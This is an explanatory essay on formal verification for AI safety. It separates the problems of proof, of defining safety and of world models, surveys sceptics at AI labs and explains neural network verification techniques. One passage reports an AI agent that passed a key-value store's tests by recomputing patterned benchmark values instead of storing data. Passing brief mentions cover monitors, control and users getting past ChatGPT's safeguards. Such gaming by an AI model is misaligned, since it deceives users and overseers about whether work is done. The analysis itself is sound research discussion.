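# Do AI labs doubt formal proof itself, or the formal definition of safety in the real world?

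## What does a proof of safety consist of, and where can it be doubted?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case the proof covers, rather than testing only some cases. Chip designers use it routinely. It also works for some sizeable programs, such as seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers have checked in full against a formal specification. For about ten years, some computer scientists have wanted AI systems to come with such proofs. The labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, rely mostly on experiments, and some of their researchers have publicly doubted that proofs of safety can work.

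That doubt may mean that nobody can prove much about a neural network with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It could also mean that words like "harm" and "deception" have no mathematical definition that matches the world, so even a flawless proof would be about the wrong thing. Looking at what goes into such a proof helps separate these two doubts.

### The parts of a proof

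A verification tool needs three inputs, which Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list as a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. Jeannette Wing, in *Trustworthy AI* (2020), writes the task as

$$E, M \models P$$

which reads "in environment *E*, system *M* satisfies property *P*". The tool answers yes or no. With a no it usually supplies a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property. With a yes, some tools supply a certificate of correctness.

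AI differs most from ordinary software in *E*. Programmers define a conventional program's correctness relative to a fixed, known machine, but a robot acts in surroundings that its designer only partly knows. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) drew this contrast early on.

The proposal at the centre of the present dispute is guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named and defined. (Seshia and Wing are among the co-authors.) An AI system belongs to the family if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from these parts:

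- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which states mathematically, in the terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which shows, with a checkable certificate or a bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be weaker than a proof of zero risk. It can be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing time. The definition also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

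In the formal version, a policy π is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system has done and observed so far. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may come next. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a score ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that score, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. The score depends only on π and *m*. The actual world affects the result only through the requirement that *m* cover it, and a proof that takes *m* as given cannot show that *m* meets this requirement.

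Dalrymple and colleagues argue for proofs of safety because testers can miss problems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its public release.

The labs' approach is empiricist, a word Anthropic uses of itself. Developers train a model, test it, have people attack it (red-teaming), release it in stages, monitor what it does, and revise. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that science usually advances by iterating against some "ground truth", which for AI safety comes mostly from training and evaluating models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes red-teaming, assessments of the model's behaviour and monitoring, with targets for 2026 and 2027. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* speaks of "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". OpenAI's *Safety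 and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such cycle. Staff used a new model internally, saw failures that the evaluations had missed, paused access, built new tests and monitors from those failures, and restored limited access. The disagreement is about the burden of proof as well as method. Fortune (2025) reported a complaint from Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, that the company's post on safety and alignment leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, want developers to show that a system is safe if it exceeds some level of risk.

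### A heater, proved safe

Suppose a controller must keep a room below 50 degrees Celsius. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees per time step with the heater on, and never rises with it off. The controller heats only when the room is at 47 degrees or less. Let $T_t$ be the temperature after *t* steps. The claim is that a room that starts at 49 degrees or less never exceeds 49.

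The proof is by induction. The claim holds at the start, by assumption. Suppose it holds at step *t*, so that $T_t \le 49$. There are two cases:

- If $T_t \le 47$, the heater may be on, and then $T_{t+1} \le T_t + 2 \le 49$.
- If $47 < T_t \le 49$, the heater is off, and so $T_{t+1} \le T_t \le 49$.

Either way the claim holds at the next step, and therefore at every step. Since 49 is below 50, the controller meets its specification.

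This example has all three parts of a safety proof. The world model is the pair of rules about how the temperature moves, the specification is "$T_t < 50$ for every *t*", and the verifier is the induction, or better, a program that checks each line of it. Testing the controller for a year would only show how it behaved that year, while the proof covers every starting temperature up to 49 and runs of any length. If someone carelessly changed the controller to heat at temperatures up to 49 degrees, the verifier would immediately find a counterexample, a room that goes from 49 to 51 in one step.

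A model is a *sound overapproximation* if it allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. A proof of safety in the model then also holds in the real world. The model need not predict exactly what will happen. For example, a model in which the heater adds at most 2 degrees is sound whether the real heater adds 0.4 degrees or 1.9.

### Three ways to break it

If a neural network with a billion parameters replaces the controller's one-line rule, the specification and the world model stay the same. The induction still needs its second case, that the heater is off above 47 degrees, but nobody can confirm that by reading the parameters, as they could by reading the rule. This is the **proof problem**, the difficulty of proving a given formal property of a given system, above all a large neural network. The difficulty depends a lot on the network's inputs. If its only input is a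 single temperature reading stored in 16 bits, an engineer can complete the proof by running the network on all 65,536 possible readings. If it also receives camera images and the residents' text messages, there are too many possible inputs to test them all. One workaround is to leave the network as it is and put a small trusted checker, a "gatekeeper", between it and the heater. Seshia and colleagues, writing when networks were far smaller, thought that a network with thousands of parameters was hard to model even if its training had stopped.

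If the specification for the one-line rule changes from "below 50 degrees" to "nobody is harmed", the induction cannot prove it, because the model includes temperatures but no people. This is the **definition problem**, the difficulty of stating a property such as harm or deception in mathematics at all. Adding people to the model would not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour the whole approach, say that it would also need formal definitions of harm and causation. They say that proposals for both exist, but that neither is easy to formalise in general and that people disagree about edge cases of harm.

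"Below 50 degrees" was not a very good stand-in for something like "nobody is harmed." A room that stays at 49 degrees all day meets the specification but could kill an elderly person inside. A controller that never turns the heater on also meets it, even in January. Having a language model write the specifications doesn't yet solve this problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal statements mostly gets the grammar right but gets the meaning right much less often. If the formal statement has the wrong meaning, a proof built on it can be valid and still give false assurance.

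The last failure occurs under the original rule and specification, when the sun shines through the window. The room is at 48 degrees with the heater off, and the sun warms it by 3 degrees, to 51. Every line of the proof is still correct, but its second case assumed that the room never warms up with the heater off, which is false for this room. This is the **world-model problem**, the difficulty of making the formal model true of the world.

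This worry is old, and a real case closely resembles the heater's. In 1960 the American early-warning system for ballistic missiles mistook a moonrise for a massive attack. Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification*, cites the incident as the kind of failure that troubled the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asked what it would have meant if someone had proved that system correct. A proof relative to a model of the sky that left out the moon would not have prevented the false alarm.

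Adding the sun to the heater model, as a rise of up to 3 degrees per step with the heater off, may well make the model sound again. But it also makes the specification impossible to prove, since the modelled room can now go from 48 to 51 whatever the controller does. The engineer needs either a finer model that includes the heat escaping through the walls, or a window blind. Seshia and colleagues expected the same problem on a larger scale for self-driving cars, where a model loose enough to allow everything that rush-hour traffic might do would probably produce so many false alarms that verification became useless. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws as worth researching, but acknowledges that they "remain challenging to construct".

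### Why the last two need separate answers

People who doubt the whole programme often say that real-world properties cannot be specified. This objection covers both the definition problem and the world-model problem, and solving one does not solve the other. An engineer with a perfect thermal model, sun included, still doesn't know which temperatures harm whom, and a perfect definition of harm wouldn't correct a model that leaves out sunlight through the window.

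*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions for software that AI agents write. It describes a requirement gap (between what people want and what they wrote down), a model gap (between the assumed conditions and the real ones) and an evaluation gap (where the checker passes a program that breaks the written requirements under the assumed conditions). In one case, an agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. Its version ran about six times faster and no correctness test caught a fault, but it did not store the data. The benchmark's values followed a pattern, so the program recalculated them whenever a test read them. The written requirements left out that a store must keep the data its users give it, which is a requirement gap. The test data were also more predictable than real data, which is a model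 gap. Fixing either gap would have left the other in place.

On their account, a sound proof closes the evaluation gap but doesn't narrow the other two. They think that for open and changing systems, people can narrow those two gaps but can't certify that they are closed. They expect this to take human judgment for the requirements and realistic, often costly testing for the model. They allow exceptions, such as an adder for 8-bit numbers. It must output (*x* + *y*) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, and under fixed rules of logic this covers everything that needs to be required or modeled. Even then, the certificate doesn't cover the adder's timing or power consumption.

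Dalrymple and colleagues also treat the parts separately, grading world models, specifications and verifiers on three different scales, so a project could pair an excellent verifier with a poor world model. But the problems are not fully independent. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who takes it, so Dalrymple and colleagues say a robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model.

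### What would make one doubt the crux

On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Bensinger, Arnold and gjm define one belief as a crux for another if changing your mind about the first would also change your mind a lot about the second. Many true objections are not cruxes. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on cruxes notes that critics often raise an objection but would still reject the view even if it were fully answered.

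Suppose a tool could prove any true formal property of any network overnight. The difficulty of proof was the crux for sceptics who would then accept proofs of safety, but not for those who would remain unconvinced because nobody can tell the tool what to prove. A sceptic can easily hold both doubts. In its post on safety and alignment, OpenAI calls formal verification "impractical for humans to implement at scale", which is a worry about proving. It also denies that all human values can be "explicitly codified into policies or rules", which is closer to a worry about defining safety.

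A proof of safety for an open-ended system requires solving all three problems, so a sceptic is right if even one is insoluble. Someone who thinks two are insoluble would change their mind only if both were solved. Progress on the proof problem alone might therefore not change their view, but that would not show that the proof problem is unimportant.

Without the imaginary tool, evidence of a researcher's crux can come from what they say and do. A researcher who names the demonstration that would change their mind has more or less named a crux. Someone who relies on machine-checked proofs where the property is already mathematical, as with a theorem, but rejects them for "this assistant harms nobody", is not objecting to proof as such. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the proof of a theorem is about what the network wrote, not about the network, so the hard form of the proof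 problem never arises. A cleaner test would use a property that is easy to state and concerns a large network itself. If tools for proving such properties became practical and a sceptic still saw no use for them in safety, the proof problem would not be their crux.

A case where the definition is already settled helps separate the definition problem from the world-model problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the forbidden sequences are on a list, nobody has to define harm to check an order against it. A sceptic who accepts the guarantee for that machine, but not for a general assistant, is probably worried about definitions. A sceptic who objects that an intruder could tamper with the hardware in some way the model leaves out is worried about the world model, and a better definition of harm would not reassure them.

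## What have the sceptics actually said?

Few researchers at the leading labs have explained in public why they doubt proofs of safety. Most of the detailed objections come from three people who wrote or spoke for themselves between 2018 and 2025, one of whom first did so before he worked at a lab. All three see some use for formal verification but doubt that it can do as much as its keenest advocates hope. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have added a few sentences in their strategy documents.

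### Specification as a deal-breaker

In February 2018, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an essay about how to stop AI systems from ever failing catastrophically. He gave his own view, and called himself "an outsider looking in" on the techniques he discussed. He thought testing would always miss something. Suppose finding the *N*th way a system can fail takes $2^N$ seconds. A month of testing would then reveal 21 failures, and a thousand months would reveal only ten more. People using the system would run into others.

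Verification would cover every input, but Christiano saw two problems with it, which he called complexity and specification.

Complexity is the problem that concerns proof. He thought it hard but "not clearly doomed", provided that developers could train the network to be easier to verify and wanted only an "easy" property, one that the network satisfies with room to spare. A rough bound is then enough. For example, if a network's output never exceeds 5 and the limit is 100, it is enough to prove that the output stays below 60.

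Specification is the definition problem, and he was more pessimistic about it. He wrote that at first sight it looks more like an "unfixable deal-breaker". He then sketched some ways of doing without a written specification, and concluded that both problems might be surmountable, though probably only in part and in combination with other methods. Quoted alone, the phrase makes him seem more hostile than he was. But he clearly found specification the harder problem, and a tool that could prove any formal property overnight would have solved only the easier one.

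When the essay reappeared on the Alignment Forum in early 2019, Rohin Shah replied that the specification problem "seems like a deal-breaker, unless combined with other methods", because nobody can write down a good specification of what people want from an AI system. Shah was then a doctoral student at Berkeley and joined DeepMind only later, so his reply is not evidence of what anyone inside a lab thought at the time.

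Shah also questioned how much work verification would take. One of Christiano's suggestions was to let an overseer stand in for the specification. The overseer is a trusted judge, perhaps a person with AI assistants, who looks at a system's input and output and decides whether the result is catastrophically bad. Most verification methods assume that checking the specification is fast and takes almost no effort, but an overseer's judgments take both time and effort. Shah's intuition was that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training the model does, and that the ratio would get worse in more complex environments. As a hypothetical example, if training takes a million judgments of one minute each, it needs about two years of an overseer's time. If verification takes a thousand times as many judgments, it needs about 1,900 years.

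Christiano wasn't convinced that the ratio is so bad in general. Some properties are so easy to satisfy that even a network with random parameters has them, while the useful behaviour may need almost all of a network's capacity. Verification might then add little to the resources needed for training. Neither of them had measurements, so it remains unclear how much verification would add. The judgments take so many resources because no formula can replace the judge, so Shah's worry follows from the definition problem.

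### An Anthropic researcher's objections

By 2024 the sceptics were responding to a more specific target, the proposals for guaranteed safe AI, and they now put the problem of proof first. Hatfield-Dodds's short talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) began with the neural network itself.

Hatfield-Dodds was on the technical staff at Anthropic, but he stressed that the views were his own. He has spent much of a PhD on testing and verification, and he maintains Hypothesis, a tool that runs Python programs on random inputs to look for violations of a stated property. He estimates that about a million developers use it. He opens his talk by saying that he is not against formal verification and quite likes it.

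Hatfield-Dodds's first complaint was that nobody can reason about a model's weights (its parameters). Even a model with a few billion weights, which he considers very small, is far too big for verification tools to produce useful results. He argued that simplifying the arithmetic doesn't help, because computers store numbers only to a limited precision. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly above 0.6, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A proof that treats the parameters as exact real numbers therefore describes a slightly different system from the one that runs, and he called its conclusions "completely irrelevant". That is too strong as a general rule, since a proof can also account for how large the rounding errors might get, but his point about size doesn't depend on the rounding argument.

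Advocates of guaranteed safe AI have mostly conceded that formally verifying a large network's weights is intractable. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper that named the approach, largely accepts this. Ammann does not think it matters much to the programme, which seeks guarantees relative to a formal world model and not about the insides of the network. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, agreed that methods for bounding a network's behaviour are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. He would instead rely on a gatekeeper, which places no limits on how the network computes a solution but requires a proof that the solution meets the specification.

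So Hatfield-Dodds and these two advocates largely agree about the hardest form of the proof problem, but disagree about whether anyone needs to solve it. If a gatekeeper works, nobody needs to, but the argument then depends entirely on the specification and the world model.

Hatfield-Dodds then attacked the world model. He argued that reality is complicated and partly unknown, so someone who offers a proof relative to a world model still has to convince him that the model matches reality closely enough and that the verification is sound. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," he said. He would rather people did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why each thing would or wouldn't happen. He was especially scathing about a proposal to have DNA synthesisers prove that their products are safe.

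Ammann replies, roughly, that moving a problem can be worthwhile if it becomes easier to inspect. Every strategy for AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and in a formal model they are at least written down where other people can check them. This is a good reply when an expert could notice that an assumption is missing from the list, as with the sunlight in the heater example. It is weaker when nobody knows what belongs on the list, which is the case Hatfield-Dodds had in mind when he called reality partly unknown.

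Hatfield-Dodds's remaining objection was to building verified software tools in place of general AI. He is "broadly a fan" of having AI write verified software, but he doesn't think it removes the need to make general AI safe, for two reasons. First, ordinary software will not beat machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so developers will go on building the less verifiable systems. Second, a tool needs only what he called "a trivial for-loop" to control a robot. A user can ask the tool which action the robot should take next, have the answer written as commands, send them to the robot, and repeat.

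This objection is about cost and competition, and it could still hold if all three technical problems were solved. A developer might have a perfect specification, a sound world model and a fast verifier, and still lose customers to a rival whose unverified system does more. An advocate could answer that governments might require proofs above some level of risk, which would bind the rival too, though whether they would is a political question.

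The talk has little on defining harm, but Hatfield-Dodds discussed the problem in comments he posted online, beginning in the summer of 2024. He had been at the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI paper was drafted, and he declined an offer of co-authorship because he thought the paper uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of everything else. He did not believe that any of the proposed approaches guaranteed safety. He saw safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology, and he thought the difficulties of defining the world model and the specification were serious in theory and fatal in practice.

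To make the point, he suggested trying to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology lab that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt is a biologist known for his work on gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. A specification that forbids releasing self-spreading genetic changes would be simple to state, but it would probably rule out some of the work that Esvelt's field exists to do. A looser specification would have to define which changes are acceptable, which is the definition problem. Checking a particular organism against it would require a model of what the organism would do outside the lab, which is the world-model problem.

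In early 2025 he replied to Ammann more bluntly, calling it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be tight enough to be useful, or that people will manage to specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. He also made three other complaints, some stronger than others.

His fairest objection was that when advocates discuss feasibility, they talk about closed, well-understood domains and leave out natural language. But when they discuss importance, he wrote, they say society needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI, which consists largely of systems that work in natural language. He granted that the two claims often come from different people. Ammann's essay supports the first half of the complaint. She calls natural language so open a domain that specifying safety formally seems intractable there, and she recommends the approach for things like electrical grids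 and supply chains, not for chatbots.

He also called the programme "vaporware", a term for software announced but never delivered. Another participant objected that the paper was less than a year old and that its supporters had promised no major projects for 2024. That objection seems reasonable for early 2025, but it gets weaker each year.

The weakest complaint was that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a running system for anomalies, which Ammann proposes as a backup. But the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor can check that. In the heater example, a thermometer could raise the alarm when the room warms up with the heater off, which is impossible under the model. However, the alarm may come too late, because the room is already over the limit by the time the thermometer registers the rise from 48 degrees to 51. A monitor is useful only if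 the system has enough margin to recover after the first anomaly.

Hatfield-Dodds has come close to saying which of these doubts, if answered, would change his mind. He described one proposed demonstration, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, as a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", and he has bet money that it will fail. A mechanical lock contains no neural network, so if the lock is the crux, the size of model weights is not, even though he put that objection first in his talk.

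Another commenter, who had done part of a PhD on generating programs automatically, agreed with him "in broad strokes". Ammann had suggested using the approach on AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, and the commenter asked her how one produces a sound overapproximation of human psychology and how one specifies that the AI won't exploit it. The first question is about the world model and the second about the definition. A third participant proposed to answer both by assuming that people are safe from any message below a certain number of bits and limiting the AI's output accordingly. Nobody knows what the number should be, as the participant admitted, and an AI that may send only a few bits is of little use as an assistant.

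### What the labs have put their names to

Six years after his reply to Christiano, Shah was the lead author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's strategy for avoiding severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper has thirty authors, including Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. It is explicitly written on the company's behalf and is the fullest official statement on formal guarantees from any of the labs discussed here.

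It is not hostile to them. Its authors write that theoretical guarantees would be ideal, and they don't think that learning from accidents is good enough for the worst risks. They give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to rule out by calculation that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Their reasons for relying on other methods are these:

- **Time.** Some approaches could give stronger guarantees, but "it is unclear that they will be ready in time". The authors find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and they want safety measures that a developer can add to current systems at short notice.
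- **Theory.** The science of deep learning cannot yet support such guarantees. The authors also doubt whether any mathematical theory could cover open-ended deployment, where a system meets situations that its developers never listed.
- **Size.** Proving that a system "will not do X" on any input is currently feasible only for small networks, although verifying parts of a larger system might be attainable.

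The point about size is an example of the proof problem, and it comes from a company that published its own research on verifying neural networks in 2019. The doubt about open-ended deployment is mostly the world-model problem. Shah and colleagues are also pessimistic about a related approach, in which researchers try to work out a network's exact algorithm from its weights. They write that success could justify very high confidence, but they consider the approach unlikely to scale and do not focus on it.

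The objection about time is different because it depends on a forecast and does not imply that anything is impossible. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could accept every technical claim in the paper and still put formal methods first. Faster progress in automated proving would also weaken the objection, unless AI capabilities in general sped up just as much. Shah and colleagues list formal methods among the long-term bets that deserve investment, alongside more basic research on how deep learning works.

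In the passage on verification, Shah and colleagues object to the size of networks and not to the lack of a specification, which was Shah's old deal-breaker. They raise the definition problem when they discuss control, their name for safeguards that should prevent harm even if the AI is trying to cause it. To argue that a monitor would catch every harmful output, developers must first define the outcomes they want to avoid. Shah and colleagues write that considering only catastrophes makes this easier, "though it remains challenging". The company's own strategy therefore treats definitions as a difficulty for the methods it prefers, which makes it hard to use the definition problem as an argument only against proof.

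The paper even gives a small role to something like a gatekeeper. Its remedies for honest mistakes by an AI, as opposed to deliberate harm, include "shields that verify the safety of AI actions". It doesn't say that a shield would need a formal proof.

OpenAI says less on the subject in its post on safety and alignment. It calls formal verification impractical for humans, but this objection is about labour and doesn't rule out AI doing the work. It also denies that rules can capture all human values, but a specification for a DNA synthesiser, or one that only forbids a few catastrophes, doesn't need to capture them all.

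There is even less evidence of what Anthropic thinks. In its 2023 strategy essay, Anthropic argues for learning by experiment, which is compatible with any of the doubts in this section, or with none. An organisation may leave proofs of model behaviour out of its plans because it thinks them impossible or premature, or because nobody on its staff works on them. It would be a mistake to read Anthropic's silence as agreement with Hatfield-Dodds, who took care to speak only for himself.

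### Since AI became good at proofs

Lab researchers sounded much more positive about formal verification in the autumn of 2026. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had a model translate one of the company's software packages into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and got 16 sets of changes fixing bugs from a couple of short prompts. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and argued that the world now needs ways to prove code free of bugs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) says that developers of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, are also talking about formal verification.

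This enthusiasm is about software. None of these statements is about proving how a large network will behave, so they don't show that the labs have changed their minds about that. Hatfield-Dodds already favoured verified software when he gave his talk. Proofs have become easier to produce, which weakens OpenAI's remark about human labour and, to some extent, DeepMind's worry about time, but doesn't settle what to prove.

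Tolmach and Klaus think the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling, even for code, because proofs have become easier to produce. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells help with both, so one might discount their view a little. But it agrees with what Christiano expected in 2018, when he had no such commercial interest.

### Who raised which doubt

| Who | Position at the time | Proof | Definition | World model | Cost or time |
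|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | OpenAI, own view | Hard, perhaps surmountable | Worse, perhaps surmountable | – | – |
| Shah, 2019 | Doctoral student, own view | – | Deal-breaker without other methods | – | Too many expensive judgments |
| Hatfield-Dodds, 2024–25 | Anthropic, own view | Weights intractable | Fatal in practice | Fatal in practice | Verified tools uncompetitive |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Google DeepMind, official | Small networks only | Raised about control, not proof | Doubtful for open-ended use | May not be ready in time |
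| OpenAI, 2025 | Official | – | Rules cannot capture all values | – | Impractical for humans at scale |

A dash means only that the objection does not appear in the statements described above. Christiano, for example, may well have worried about world models in 2018.

These five rows are a very small sample, and two of them come from Shah. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, and his essay is nearly nine years old. The sample is also skewed towards people who care enough about the subject to argue about it on specialist forums. Hatfield-Dodds and Shah both studied program verification or something close to it as graduate students, so their objections are better informed than the average lab employee's and probably less typical. Thousands of people work at these companies, and nobody seems to have surveyed a representative group of them.

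The sample can support only a claim about the arguments. Every individual in the table raised the definition problem, including the two who also thought hard about proof. The one who has named a crux chose a case without a neural network. Nobody in the table claims that a correct proof fails to establish its own conclusion. How common each doubt is among lab researchers remains unknown, so the claim that "the labs think that safety cannot be formalised" goes well beyond what anyone has shown.

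## Can anything useful be proved about a large neural network?

Suppose someone has already stated the property mathematically, so that only the proof remains. Hatfield-Dodds thought that even a few billion weights were far too many for verification tools. Results so far mostly support his view for proofs that cover a wide range of inputs. But size is only part of the difficulty, and a network with two neurons is enough to illustrate the rest.

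### Why cheap bounds blow up

Many networks are built from a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0, so that ReLU(*x*) = max(*x*, 0). Take a network that feeds one number *x* to two identical neurons and subtracts one result from the other:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

The output is always 0. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that it stays between −0.3 and 0.3 whenever *x* is between 0 and 1. The cheapest general method is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a range and works out the ranges layer by layer:

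1. The input lies in [0, 1].
2. ReLU never decreases, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of the range. Each neuron's output lies in [0, 1].
3. The smallest conceivable difference is 0 − 1 = −1, and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1. The output lies in [−1, 1].

This range is correct, since it contains 0, but it is too wide to prove the claim. By step 3 the method no longer tracks that both neurons received the same *x*, so it includes the case where one neuron gives 0 and the other gives 1. In a deep network, the method computes each layer's ranges from the loose ranges of the layer before, and they usually get looser. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that severe overapproximation can lead to "stupid mistakes", but adds that such methods work well in practice.

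The engineer can tighten the result by cutting the input range into four pieces. If *x* lies between 0.25 and 0.5, so does each neuron's output, and the difference lies in [−0.25, 0.25]. The other three pieces give the same bounds, so the claim holds for the whole range. With *d* inputs, each cut into four pieces, the engineer must check $4^d$ cases. Ten inputs need about a million cases. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the number of cases has 1,850 digits.

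A better method keeps track of where the ranges came from. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses zonotopes to follow sets of inputs through a network. A zonotope expresses each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns. Here *x* becomes 0.5 + 0.5*e*, where *e* is between −1 and 1. Both neurons' values contain the same *e*, so the subtraction gives exactly 0 without any cutting.

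That works because *x* is never negative, so ReLU is a straight line over the whole range. If *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, ReLU bends in the middle, and the zonotope has to cover the bend with a sloping band:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e_1$$

The second neuron gets its own band, with a new unknown $e_2$, so the difference is $0.25(e_1 - e_2)$, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. This is narrower than the [−1, 1] that plain intervals would give, but it still doesn't prove the claim.

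### Exact methods and their limit

An exact method treats the two sides of the bend separately. If *x* is at least 0, both neurons output *x*, and if *x* is below 0, both output 0. The difference is therefore 0 for every *x*.

The same trick works for any ReLU network. Once we fix which neurons are "on" (passing their input through) and which are "off" (giving 0), the whole network is a linear function, and standard software can quickly find its largest and smallest values. But if 300 neurons could each be on or off, there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is too many to check one by one.

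A better method can't always avoid this. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding such properties for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be used to solve every other NP-complete problem quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any of these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The idea of the proof is to disguise a logic puzzle as a network. Let the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* be 0 for false and 1 for true. For the condition "*a* or *b* or not *c*", build the neuron

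$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - (1 - c))$$

For each condition in the puzzle, one neuron outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network adds up these outputs and uses a few more neurons to rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Deciding whether the total can ever be 0 is then the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

This theorem is about the worst case. The annual contest for verification tools includes 100 networks built in this way, from puzzles with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all of them. NP-completeness means that every fast tool will fail on some networks, but these may not include the one someone wants to verify.

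The best tools combine bounds that are quick to compute with exact case-splitting, in a scheme called branch and bound. The tool first computes a quick bound and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two, either by cutting an input range or by taking one neuron as on in one half and off in the other, and computes a bound for each half. It never has to split a half that a quick bound has already settled, so a good bound near the start can eliminate an enormous number of later cases.

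### What DeepMind tried in 2019

DeepMind used to have a team working on this, the Robust and Verified Deep Learning group. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the group's work. It opens with a picture of a sloth that a classifier labelled a race car, with more than 99 per cent confidence, after each pixel was changed by at most 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1.

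The group's best-known contribution was to use interval bounds during training. The bounds are quick to compute and change smoothly with the parameters, so training can shrink them while also improving the network's answers. The group measured success by the provable error rate, the highest error rate that any attacker could cause with changes of a permitted size. It brought this rate below the previous best on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes), although other researchers had thought interval bounds too crude for that.

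For trained networks, the group computed an upper limit on the largest possible violation of the property. If the limit is zero, the property holds. If it isn't, the property may still hold, because the limit may be higher than the largest actual violation.

By 2019, Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind had acknowledged that both proving and defining correct behaviour were difficult. They wrote that formal verification did "not easily scale to modern deep learning systems", which might have hundreds of millions of parameters and little structure to exploit. They also wrote that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and hoped that future systems could learn part of the specification from human feedback.

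This work continued, mostly at universities. Two members of the 2019 group later helped develop a successor to their training method, and the 2026 competition includes six networks trained with that successor. None of the 13 tools in the competition came from a leading AI lab, and DeepMind's 2025 strategy relies mainly on other methods.

### Training a network to be easy to verify

Christiano's 2018 essay had suggested something similar to DeepMind's method, that developers might train a network to be easier to verify. The two-neuron network shows why this could work, because networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The two neurons cancel, so a network that multiplied each neuron's output by 0 would compute the same function, and interval bounds for that version give exactly [0, 0].

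In practice, networks trained to be easy to verify are less accurate. The six networks in the competition are image classifiers, and the usual test is whether small changes to a picture can alter the answer. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value (about the size that changed the sloth's label to race car), one network classified 83.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66 per cent would stay correct under every permitted change. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same design fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Networks trained without such constraints classify well over 90 per cent of these pictures correctly.

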